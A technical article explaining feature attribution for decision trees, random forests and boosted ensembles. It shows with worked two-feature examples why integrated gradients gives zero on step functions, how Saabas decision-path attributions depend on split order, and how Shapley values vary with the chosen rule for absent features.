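# Feature attribution for decision trees and tree ensembles, compared with integrated gradients

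## Feature attribution, and why a tree's gradient is of no use

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction among its inputs, or features. If a model scores loan applications from income, debt and length of credit history, the attributions are three numbers that measure how much each feature raised or lowered one applicant's score. Decision trees, and the ensembles that add or average many of them, are an obvious target for attribution because they predict well on tabular data and are heavily used by banks and hospitals. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to tell a declined applicant the main factors behind the decision. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) points out that attributions for individual applicants are one way to find those factors.

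Two of the best-known attribution methods are the Shapley value and integrated gradients (IG). The Shapley value comes from 1950s game theory and needs only a model's outputs. IG, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) proposed for neural networks, needs the model's derivatives, which for a tree are zero almost everywhere.

### Trees, forests and boosted trees as step functions

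A decision tree is a set of nested if-then-else rules. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) uses the standard recursive definition, in which a tree is either a leaf, which holds a score, or an internal node, which holds a feature, a threshold and two subtrees. To make a prediction, a program starts at the top node (the root), compares the input's value for that node's feature with the threshold, moves to one of the subtrees based on the result, and repeats until it reaches a leaf, whose score is the prediction. The nodes along the way form the input's decision path.

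Each comparison involves a single feature, so each split cuts the input space with a flat wall at right angles to one axis, and each leaf ends up owning a box. scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the user guide of a popular Python library, describes how training chooses the walls. At each node the algorithm searches for the feature and threshold that make the two resulting groups of training examples most uniform, then does the same inside each group. Under squared-error loss a leaf's score is simply the mean target value of the training examples in its box. Domke, in *Statistical Machine Learning Notes 12 Trees*, writes the result in one line:

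$$f(x)=\sum_m c_m\,\mathbf{1}[x\in R_m]$$

Here $R_m$ is the $m$-th box, $c_m$ is its score, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the input lies in the box and 0 otherwise. This is a step function, which is constant within regions and jumps at their borders.

Combining trees makes the steps finer but doesn't remove them. A random forest averages trees trained on different random samples of the data. Suppose one tree outputs 1 when $x\ge 0.3$ and another outputs 1 when $x\ge 0.6$, with 0 otherwise. Their average is a staircase with the values 0, ½ and 1. Course notes from EPFL show a forest of 200 trees whose fit looks much smoother than that of a single tree of the same depth, but is still a staircase.

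Boosting starts from a constant and adds one regression tree at a time, choosing each new tree to reduce the remaining loss (*Robust XGBoosting for Regression*, 2026). *XGBoost* (2016), one of the standard boosting systems, predicts by summing the scores of the leaves that an input reaches across all the trees. An ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6 can have 32,000 leaves, and the boundaries of their boxes divide the input space into a fine grid with one constant value per cell. In a classifier, the sum of leaf scores is the raw score, which an increasing function, usually the logistic curve, converts to a probability.

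### The attribution problem

An attribution always compares the explained input, $x$, whose prediction needs explaining, with a baseline, $x'$, which serves as a reference. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people blame a cause for an outcome by imagining the outcome without it. For image models, they suggest a black image. Tabular data has no equally obvious baseline, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual choices, including a row of zeros, the population mean, and rows drawn from the training data. Sometimes the baseline is a real earlier case. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank stress tests and loss forecasts, uses the previous run's inputs as the baseline to explain why the new forecast differs.

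Given the model $f$ and the two inputs, an attribution method returns one number $a_i$ for each of the $n$ features. The most common demand on these numbers is completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = f(x)-f(x')$$

Completeness matters most when someone uses the score as a quantity. An insurer that charges one customer 200 dollars more than the reference customer will want the attributions to add up to 200 dollars. However, completeness determines only the sum of the attributions. If there are two features and the score differs from the reference score by 1, the attributions (1, 0), (½, ½) and (7, −6) are all complete.

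### A two-feature tree

A very small tree is enough to tell the methods apart. It has two features, and its output is

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_1\ge 0.3 \text{ and } x_2\ge 0.6\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The explained input is (1, 1), where $f=1$, and the baseline is (0, 0), where $f=0$. In a complete attribution, the values for $x_1$ and $x_2$ therefore sum to 1.

Two different trees compute this function. Tree A splits on $x_1$ at the root, and tree B splits on $x_2$ at the root:

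```
Tree A                        Tree B

x1 >= 0.3 ?                   x2 >= 0.6 ?
  no  -> 0                      no  -> 0
  yes -> x2 >= 0.6 ?            yes -> x1 >= 0.3 ?
           no  -> 0                      no  -> 0
           yes -> 1                      yes -> 1
```

The boxes differ. Tree A has one leaf for everything with $x_1<0.3$, whatever the value of $x_2$, while tree B has one leaf for everything with $x_2<0.6$. Both give those leaves the score 0, so the outputs agree at every point of the plane. (Here an input exactly on a threshold goes to the "yes" side. scikit-learn sends such an input the other way, which changes nothing away from the threshold itself.)

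### Integrated gradients, and where its proof breaks

In a linear model the division is easy. If $f(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n$, then feature $i$ accounts for $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$ of the difference, and the weight $w_i$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$. In a nonlinear model the derivative varies with the input, and its value at the explained input can be very misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. This function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The output rises by 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the derivative at 2 is zero, so an attribution based on it would assign zero to the only feature.

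Their remedy was to collect the derivative all the way from the baseline to the explained input, along the straight-line path $x'+\alpha(x-x')$ with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the ReLU example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. The feature moves by 2, so its attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, which correctly equals the change in the function's output.

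For smooth models the attributions always add up, and the proof takes three steps. Write $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ for the model's output along the path. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 turns the right-hand side into the sum of the IG attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the left-hand side becomes $g(1)-g(0) = f(x)-f(x')$. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the path, computing the model's gradient at each.

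Sarpong and Commey work through a smooth analogue of the two-feature tree, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the path is $(\alpha,\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which equals $\alpha$ on the path and integrates to ½, so $x_1$ gets ½ and, by symmetry, so does $x_2$. From the baseline (1, 0), only $x_2$ changes, so it gets 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. Both answers are correct because they compare the input with different baselines.

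The two-feature tree is also a product, but of two yes-or-no conditions. Along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), its output starts at 0, jumps to 1, and stays there. The partial derivatives are zero on both flat stretches and undefined at the jump, where the change in output divided by the change in input grows without limit as the interval shrinks. A single point adds nothing to an integral, whatever value one assigns there, so both integrals are 0. The attributions are therefore (0, 0), which sum to 0 where completeness requires 1. IG worked for the ReLU function because the function sloped somewhere along the path, even though it was flat at the explained input. A tree, forest or boosted ensemble has no such slope between any pair of inputs.

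The completeness proof for integrated gradients fails for trees because the fundamental theorem of calculus does not apply to them. Sundararajan and colleagues state the result for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, which includes trees. The condition that rules trees out, continuity everywhere, appears only in a footnote. Strictly, even continuity is too weak. The Cantor function is continuous and has derivative zero almost everywhere, yet it increases from 0 to 1. *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) uses it in several counterexamples. The theorem needs absolute continuity along the path, which means that integrating the slope gives the total change. Networks made of the usual layers have this property.

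Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow compute a tree's gradient without raising an error. They obtain gradients by automatic differentiation, which handles an if-then-else by differentiating whichever branch the input takes. Lee and colleagues proved that for nearly all programs in practical use, the result is the true derivative at almost every input. When a tree's branches end in constants, the true derivative is zero except at the thresholds, where no derivative exists, and the software returns zero in both cases. PyTorch's documentation does warn that the computation is valid only if each elementary function is differentiable.

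*Smoothing Methods for Automatic Differentiation Across Conditional Branches* (2023) describes the same problem in the simplest case, a function that is 0 up to $x=0$ and 1 beyond it. Automatic differentiation gives the correct derivative at every point except $x=0$ but no information about the jump, and averaging over many sample points does not help. IG is computed numerically as such an average, so it adds up zeros however many points it samples along the path. Explaining the probability instead of the raw score also gives zero, because the chain rule multiplies the slope of the logistic curve by the zero gradient of the score.

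Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) therefore wrote in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that IG does not apply to models like tree ensembles. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) had already made the same observation about the original formula in *Generalized Integrated Gradients*. They proposed a repair that credits each jump in the model's output along the path to the feature whose threshold the path crosses.

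### Shapley values

The Shapley value involves no derivatives, so a step function poses no difficulty for it. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among the players. For a model, the features are the players, and a value function $v(S)$ gives the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ count as known. With $N$ for the set of all $n$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

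$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, which is how much the output changes when $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features arrive one at a time in random order. The members of $S$ can be ordered in $|S|!$ ways before $i$, and the remaining $n-|S|-1$ features in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways after it, so $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders have exactly $S$ before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders.

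With three features, for instance, $i$ arrives at an empty room in two of the six orders, finds one particular other feature there in one order, finds the remaining feature alone in another, and comes last in two. The weights are ⅓, ⅙, ⅙ and ⅓. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula shrinks to

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})\bigr]$$

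Viewing the values as averages over orders also explains why they add up. Within any one order, each marginal contribution starts where the previous one ended, so the contributions sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. This sum is the same for every order, so averaging doesn't change it. If $v(N)$ is the prediction for the explained input and $v(\varnothing)$ is the prediction for the baseline, this is completeness.

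Computing Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation because the formula runs over every subset of the features, and 20 features already have more than a million subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit of brute force at about 20 features for models in general. A fitted tree also needs a full row of feature values, so it doesn't determine what $v(S)$ should be when some are missing. The analyst has to choose a rule for absent features, and different rules give different Shapley values for the same prediction.

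### What the axioms settle

Both methods owe much of their standing to axioms, conditions that a reasonable attribution ought to meet. Besides completeness, four come up constantly:

- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on receives zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for $a f_1+b f_2$ are $a$ times those for $f_1$ plus $b$ times those for $f_2$.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the function, and the two have equal values in the explained input and equal values in the baseline, they receive equal attributions.
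- Implementation invariance: two models with the same output for every input receive the same attributions.

If an attribution method is linear, a program can explain each tree in an ensemble separately and add the results. Each tree is itself a weighted sum of box indicators, so a rule for one box gives a rule for the whole forest. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses this to extend its formulas to single trees and random forests. This works for the raw score, but the probability is a nonlinear function of that score, so the attributions of the separate trees no longer simply add.

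Trees A and B test whether an attribution method satisfies the axiom of implementation invariance. A method that uses only the function $f$ gives both trees the same attributions, while a method that uses the order of the splits might not. Such pairs are plausible in practice. Filom and colleagues construct two trees that compute an identical function and score almost equally well on the impurity measure used in training, so little in the data favors one layout over the other. scikit-learn's guide also warns that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree.

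The axioms place few constraints on the attributions for the two-feature tree. Dummy does not apply because both features matter. Symmetry does not apply to $f$ because the thresholds differ, so $f(0.4, 0.7)=1$ but $f(0.7, 0.4)=0$. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to 1 but does not determine how to divide that total between the features.

Shapley proved that, for a given value function, his formula is the only one satisfying completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. The proof breaks any game into simple ones whose value is 1 when all members of some group $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. In each simple game, dummy gives zero to everyone outside $T$, while symmetry and completeness give $1/|T|$ to each member. Linearity then combines these attributions into those for the original game. The theorem doesn't determine which value function to use, and Sundararajan and Najmi argue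 that with so many in use for models, the uniqueness result loses its meaning.

IG has a similar history. The 2017 paper argued that IG was the only symmetric method within a certain class, but other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved four new uniqueness results, each with a different set of axioms, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Each method is therefore unique under assumptions that the other does not share.

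The choice between them depends on what someone wants to know about the tree. They may want to know which features are responsible each time the fitted function's output changes on the way from the baseline to the explained input. Or they may want to know what the function does when features are withheld, and how much the prediction shifts as each becomes known.

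## Adding up changes along the path through the tree

The simplest way to attribute a tree's prediction is to follow the input's decision path from the root to a leaf and credit the change in the average prediction at each split to the feature that the split tests. This requires no derivatives or subsets of features. Integrated gradients uses a straight-line path instead.

The method is usually named after Ando Saabas, who described it in a 2014 blog post, *Interpreting random forests*, and later released a Python package for it, treeinterpreter. Saabas worked it out independently, but the software project *tree explainer* traces the idea to a 2011 paper on regression models by Kuz'min and colleagues in *Molecular Informatics*. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (Palczewska and colleagues, 2013) extended it to classifiers.

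### The calculation

Like the leaves, the nodes higher up have mean target values, each taken over all the training examples that pass through the node, and the root's mean covers the whole training set. Write $v_0,v_1,\dots,v_d$ for the nodes on the decision path of the explained input $x$, from the root $v_0$ to the leaf $v_d$, and $m(v)$ for the mean at node $v$. The attribution of feature $i$ is

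$$a_i(x)=\sum_{k<d\,:\;v_k\text{ splits on }i}\bigl[m(v_{k+1})-m(v_k)\bigr]$$

A feature that the path tests three times collects three changes, and a feature that it never tests gets zero.

Completeness takes one line to prove. Each step belongs to exactly one feature, so summing over the features sums over all the steps, and every mean between the root and the leaf appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

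$$\sum_i a_i(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\bigl[m(v_{k+1})-m(v_k)\bigr]=m(v_d)-m(v_0)=f(x)-m(v_0)$$

The reference prediction is therefore the training mean, which Saabas calls the bias. The analyst does not choose a baseline.

Saabas compares the result to a linear regression, which also writes a prediction as a constant plus one term per feature. A regression has a fixed coefficient for each feature, but in a tree a feature's contribution also depends on the other features, because they help decide which nodes the input visits. One reader of the post ran the package on two houses that differed only in living area, and found that the number of rooms contributed −96 for one house and −44 for the other. Saabas replied that changing the feature at the root can send an input into a different branch, where the tree may test different features. Some of this variation is legitimate, since an extra room may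 be worth more in a large house, but some can also come from the way the tree happens to arrange its splits.

For an ensemble, a program runs the calculation on each tree and combines the results the same way the model combines its trees, averaging them for a random forest and adding them for boosted trees. In boosted trees, the numbers at the nodes are mean leaf scores, and the attributions explain the raw score.

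The calculation is very fast because the means do not depend on the input being explained. A program computes them once, then explains each prediction with one subtraction per level of each tree. For an ensemble of 500 trees of depth 6, that is at most 3,000 subtractions per prediction.

### The same function, different attributions

To apply the method to the two-feature tree, suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent in the training data and uniform between 0 and 1. Then 70% of the examples satisfy $x_1\ge 0.3$, 40% satisfy $x_2\ge 0.6$, and 28% satisfy both, so the root mean is 0.28. With the means written in front of the splits, the two trees look like this:

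```
Tree A                            Tree B

0.28  x1 >= 0.3 ?                 0.28  x2 >= 0.6 ?
  no  -> 0                          no  -> 0
  yes -> 0.40  x2 >= 0.6 ?          yes -> 0.70  x1 >= 0.3 ?
                 no  -> 0                          no  -> 0
                 yes -> 1                          yes -> 1
```

In tree A, the explained input (1, 1) moves the mean from 0.28 to 0.40 at the split on $x_1$ and from 0.40 to 1 at the split on $x_2$. The attributions are 0.12 and 0.60. In tree B, $x_2$ comes first and gets 0.70 − 0.28 = 0.42, which leaves 0.30 for $x_1$. Both pairs add up to 0.72, the prediction minus the root mean, but $x_1$ gets two and a half times as much in tree B as in tree A. Other inputs fare worse:

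| Explained input | Tree | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| (1, 1) | B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| (0, 1) | A | −0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| (0, 1) | B | −0.70 | 0.42 | −0.28 |
| (0, 0) | A | −0.28 | 0 | −0.28 |
| (0, 0) | B | 0 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

At (0, 0) the whole shortfall goes to $x_1$ in tree A and to $x_2$ in tree B, because each tree reaches a leaf after a single test.

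A little algebra shows where the numbers come from. If a share $p$ of a node's training examples goes the same way as the explained input, the node's mean is $p$ times the mean of that branch plus $1-p$ times the mean of the other. The credit for the split is then

$$(1-p)\,\bigl[m(\text{branch taken})-m(\text{other branch})\bigr]$$

So a split gets more credit when few training examples pass the test and when the two branches differ a lot. At the root of tree A, passing $x_1\ge 0.3$ adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, because $x_2$ has not been tested yet and the better branch averages only 0.4. In tree B, the same test comes after $x_2$ has passed, so its branches lead to 0 and 1, and passing adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

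The two trees have identical outputs but different attributions, so the method fails implementation invariance. This may be acceptable to someone debugging tree A, because the tree does test $x_1$ first and the attributions can be seen as a faithful description of its computation. That is a poor defense for a lender, who could replace tree A with tree B and make the same decision about every applicant, yet give the applicants different reasons.

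### Too little credit near the root

When a tree requires several conditions to hold at once, the method gives more credit to splits nearer the leaf. Suppose a tree outputs 1 when ten independent yes-or-no features are all "yes", and each is "yes" for half the training examples. The mean output at the root is 1/1024, and each "yes" doubles it. For an input with ten "yes" values, the last split raises the mean from ½ to 1 and gets a credit of ½, the split above it gets ¼, and the root split gets 1/1024, although all ten features play the same part in the function. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found this pattern in trees for such functions and called it particularly troubling, because training picks the splits near the root first and they are likely to be the most important.

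The bias can also favor the root feature. If a tree outputs 1 when either of two such features is "yes", an input with two "yes" values reaches its leaf after one test. The root feature then gets all the credit (¼), and the other feature gets none.

Saabas described a related failure in a follow-up post, *Random forest interpretation* (2016), using an exclusive-or function, which is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes". Knowing only one feature leaves the mean at ½, so the root feature gets 0 and the other gets the whole change, which Saabas called "clearly wrong". Version 0.2 of treeinterpreter therefore added joint contributions, which credit each change to the whole group of features tested so far. Joint contributions fix the exclusive-or case, but they no longer provide one number per feature, and they still depend on the order of the splits. For the input (1, 1), tree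 A would give 0.12 to $x_1$ alone and 0.60 to the pair, while tree B would give 0.42 to $x_2$ alone and 0.30 to the pair.

### A feature matters more and its credit falls

The best-known objection comes from Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*. They compare two small models of disease risk with two yes-or-no features, Fever and Cough, and equally many training examples in each of the four combinations. The original model outputs 80 if both symptoms are present and 0 otherwise. The changed model is the same except that it adds 10 whenever Cough is "yes", so it relies more on Cough. The explained patient has both symptoms, and the mean prediction depends on which of them the model knows about:

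| Known symptoms | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 25 |
| Fever | 40 | 45 |
| Cough | 40 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 90 |

Learning about Cough now raises the mean by 25 instead of 20 when Fever is unknown, and by 45 instead of 40 when Fever is known. Cough's attribution should therefore rise, or at least not fall. Lundberg and colleagues call this requirement consistency.

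The original tree splits on Fever first, so Fever gets 40 − 20 = 20 and Cough gets 80 − 40 = 40. In the changed model, Cough is more informative, so the tree splits on it first. Cough now gets 50 − 25 = 25 and Fever gets 90 − 50 = 40. Cough's credit drops from 40 to 25 because the model relies on it more, and Fever's credit doubles even though its role has not changed.

The drop comes entirely from the new split order. If the changed tree had kept Fever at the root, Cough would have received 90 − 45 = 45, a rise of 5. This makes the objection more serious in practice, because training tends to move a feature toward the root as it becomes more useful, and in trees like these a feature gets the least credit at the root.

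The same paper tested which division people find natural. It showed the original model's tree to 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace, and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. An equal split was the most common answer. Fewer people gave more to Fever, which the tree tests first, and fewer still gave more to Cough, as the decision-path method does. In a larger version with twelve scenarios, Lundberg and colleagues found in 2019 that Shapley values matched the consensus in every scenario, while the decision-path method differed from it in several of the nonlinear ones. These studies are modest evidence, because they show what looks fair to laypeople in a tree with two splits, and an attribution can look fair without being useful. The consistency failure doesn't depend on these intuitions.

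### One order out of many

The common cause of these failures is easier to see in terms of Shapley values. Let $v(S)$ be the tree's mean prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. At a split on a known feature, the calculation follows the explained input. At any other split, it averages the two branches, weighted by their numbers of training examples. In tree A, $v(\varnothing)=0.28$, $v(\{1\})=0.40$ and $v(\{1,2\})=1$, which are the means along the decision path. The attributions 0.12 and 0.60 are therefore the marginal contributions of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when $x_1$ is added first. Tree B gives the marginal contributions for the opposite order.

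The decision-path method uses only the order in which the tree tests the features for a given input, whereas a Shapley value averages over all orders. In the risk example, averaging over both orders would correctly raise Cough's credit from 30 in the original model to 35 in the changed one.

The correspondence is exact only if no path through the tree tests the same feature twice. Suppose a tree checks whether income is at least 30,000 and later whether it is at least 50,000. Between the two checks, the node mean reflects partial knowledge of income. A Shapley calculation can't represent this partial knowledge because it treats each feature as either known or absent.

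The trees in an ensemble may split on features in different orders. Lundberg and colleagues proved that in an infinite ensemble of completely random, fully grown trees with only yes-or-no features, the decision-path attributions equal the Shapley values for this value function. Every order then occurs equally often, so averaging over trees is equivalent to averaging over orders. In their benchmark on kidney-disease data, the approximation improved as the number of trees grew. But there is no reason to expect full convergence in a boosted ensemble, where splits are chosen to reduce the loss and strong features can repeatedly appear near the root.

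### Where it survives, and what the speed is worth

The method is still readily available in software. Treeinterpreter handles scikit-learn's decision trees, random forests and extra-trees models, and ELI5, another Python library, applies the same idea to XGBoost. In *Random Forest Prediction Decomposition and Feature Importance Measure*, Sun (2025) reimplements treeinterpreter in R and also uses its output to calculate how much each feature reduces impurity across a whole dataset. This classic importance measure also credits each split's improvement to the feature that split tests, so it depends on split order in the same way.

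XGBoost offers the method as the `approx_contribs` option. According to the *Prediction* page of its documentation, this option runs only on CPUs, while the exact Shapley calculation also runs on GPUs.

By 2018 there was already less reason to use a shortcut. Lundberg and colleagues reported that year that their exact algorithm could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 in 0.08 seconds. XGBoost now uses a faster version. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, timed it on twelve XGBoost models and found it 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as the earlier algorithm on a CPU. The slowest of the twelve models had 1,000 trees with about 3,700 leaves each, and computing exact values for 1,000 predictions took 7.7 seconds.

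At that rate, explaining a million predictions from a very large model would take a little over two hours on the same machine. A company that explains hundreds of millions of predictions a day, or must return each explanation within a millisecond, might still want the shortcut. For a single loan applicant, the shortcut saves less than a hundredth of a second, and its explanation can change when the lender rearranges the tree.

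## Shapley values for trees: what it means for a feature to be absent

To calculate Shapley values for a tree, an analyst needs a rule for handling the features outside $S$ in the value function $v(S)$. The four common rules all give the tree's actual prediction when $S$ contains every feature, but they can disagree when some features are absent.

### Four ways to leave a feature out

The simplest rule fills the gaps from a single baseline $x'$:

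$$v(S)=f(x_S,\;x'_{N\setminus S})$$

The features in $S$ keep their values from the explained input, and the rest take theirs from the baseline. The resulting baseline Shapley values measure how much each feature contributed to the difference between the model's outputs for these two rows. They require a baseline worth comparing with, but no assumption about how the data are distributed.

The interventional rule, which some papers call marginal, does this for every row $b^{(1)},\dots,b^{(m)}$ in a set of background data and averages the outputs:

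$$v(S)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m} f(x_S,\;b^{(j)}_{N\setminus S})$$

The interventional value function $v$ treats the known features as if someone had set them by hand and left everything else alone, which breaks any correlation between known and absent features. It measures how the model's output responds when some inputs change and the others do not. Because the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, interventional Shapley values are baseline Shapley values averaged over the background rows.

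The conditional rule averages only over cases that share the known features of the explained input:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

For example, if the applicant's income is known to be high, the average gives more weight to the long credit histories that tend to go with high incomes. Conditional values measure how much knowing each feature would shift the best guess at the model's output. They rely on a good estimate of the features' joint distribution, which is hard to get when there are many features.

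The path-dependent rule averages the two branches at each split on an absent feature, weighted by their training counts, as in the comparison with decision-path attributions. It needs no data beyond the counts stored in the tree, but its assumption about how the features are distributed is harder to state. Scott Lundberg, the algorithm's lead author, told Sundararajan and Najmi in an email that the features implicitly follow "the distribution generated by the tree". This means $v(S)$ is the average prediction if every split on an absent feature sends the input down a random branch, with probabilities proportional to the training counts.

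When the features are independent, the conditional, interventional and path-dependent rules give the same attributions, apart from sampling error. On the independent data used earlier for the two-feature tree, all three give (0.21, 0.51) for both tree A and tree B. This is the average of the two trees' decision-path attributions, (0.12, 0.60) and (0.30, 0.42).

### The two-feature tree on correlated data

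The single-baseline calculation needs only four outputs of the tree. With the baseline (0, 0) and the explained input (1, 1), $f(0,0)$, $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ are all 0, and $f(1,1)$ is 1. Whichever feature is added last contributes 1 and the other 0. Each feature is last in one of the two orders, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

For the other rules, suppose $x_1$ still passes its threshold in 70% of the rows and $x_2$ in 40%, but both pass in 35% instead of 28%. Then 35% of the rows pass only $x_1$, 5% pass only $x_2$, and 25% pass neither. The mean prediction, $v(\varnothing)$, is 0.35.

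In tree A, half of the rows that pass $x_1$ also pass $x_2$ (0.35 / 0.70), so the path-dependent $v(\{1\})$ is 0.50. If only $x_2$ is known, the calculation averages over the root split on $x_1$. It gives weight 0.7 to the "yes" branch, where the known $x_2$ leads to a score of 1, and 0.3 to the "no" branch, where the score is 0. So $v(\{2\})=0.70$, and

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.50-0.35)+\tfrac12(1-0.70)=0.225$$

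$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.70-0.35)+\tfrac12(1-0.50)=0.425$$

In tree B, the root splits on $x_2$. Of the rows that pass it, 87.5% also pass $x_1$ (0.35 / 0.40), so $v(\{2\})=0.875$. If only $x_1$ is known, the calculation averages over the root and gets $v(\{1\})=0.40$. Then

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.40-0.35)+\tfrac12(1-0.875)=0.0875$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.875-0.35)+\tfrac12(1-0.40)=0.5625$$

The interventional rule ignores the layout of the tree. With $x_1$ set to 1, the output is 1 for the 40% of background rows that pass $x_2$. With $x_2$ set to 1, it is 1 for the 70% that pass $x_1$. For both trees,

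$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(0.40-0.35)+\tfrac12(1-0.70)=0.175$$

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12(0.70-0.35)+\tfrac12(1-0.40)=0.475$$

To compute the conditional values, we also assume that once we know whether a feature passed, its exact value gives no further information about the other feature. Then $v(\{1\})=0.50$ and $v(\{2\})=0.875$.

| Value function | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
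|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Interventional | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.475 |
| Conditional | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.1375 | 0.5125 |
| Path-dependent, tree A | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.225 | 0.425 |
| Path-dependent, tree B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.875 | 0.0875 | 0.5625 |

### Path-dependent values change with the tree

The credit still depends on the tree's layout after averaging over both orders. In this example, $x_1$ gets more than 2.5 times as much credit in tree A as in tree B.

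The table also shows why. In tree A, $v(\{1\})$ is the conditional value, because the calculation follows $x_1$ at the root and then averages over the rows that took the same branch. But $v(\{2\})$ is the interventional value, because the calculation averages over $x_1$ before it uses $x_2$. In tree B the two are reversed. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), which explains models of students' learning, describes path-dependent values as roughly true to the data and interventional values as true to the model. This overstates how well path-dependent values reflect the data, since in this example they account for the correlation only for the feature at the root.

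*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* gives two nearly interchangeable trees whose path-dependent values can rank the features in opposite orders. Both trees output 2.03 when $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, they output 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. For the 27% of the data where the output is 1, the path-dependent values for $(x_1, x_2)$ are about (−0.49, −0.25) in the tree that splits on $x_2$ first and (−0.29, −0.45) in the tree that splits on $x_1$ first. So $x_1$ contributes most to the low prediction in the first tree, while $x_2$ contributes most in the second. The interventional values are about (−0.40, −0.35) for both trees.

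Even the sign of a path-dependent attribution can differ between two trees that compute the same function. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) constructed two trees that output 10 when two features are both low or both high, and −5 otherwise. For an input with two low values, the path-dependent attribution of $x_1$ is 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, while the interventional value is 1.5 in both. They also proved that as the sample grows, the path-dependent values can converge to something other than the interventional ones, even though the training counts converge to the true proportions.

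The differences are often large on real data too. Liu and colleagues trained XGBoost models on 96 benchmark datasets and split each model's predictions into main effects and interactions, once with the path-dependent weights and once with the full background data. In 33 of the datasets, the importance of at least one leading component differed by more than 30%. They compared these components, which can be used to calculate Shapley values, rather than the Shapley values themselves.

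Seldon's *TreeSHAP*, the documentation of a Python explanation library, notes that the "training count" at a node is a count of rows only for some models and loss functions. In general, it is the sum of the second derivatives of the loss at those rows. In boosted classifiers with the usual logistic loss, rows with confident predictions have small second derivatives, so they barely affect the branch weights.

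People may not know which version they are using. TreeSHAP, Lundberg and colleagues' software for trees, offers both, and its recent releases default to the interventional one, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library, have the path-dependent version built in, and Wettenstein and colleagues describe that version as the most widely used in practice. A report that mentions only "SHAP values" therefore leaves out which version was used, and that choice could change the top-ranked feature.

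### What the interventional rule guarantees

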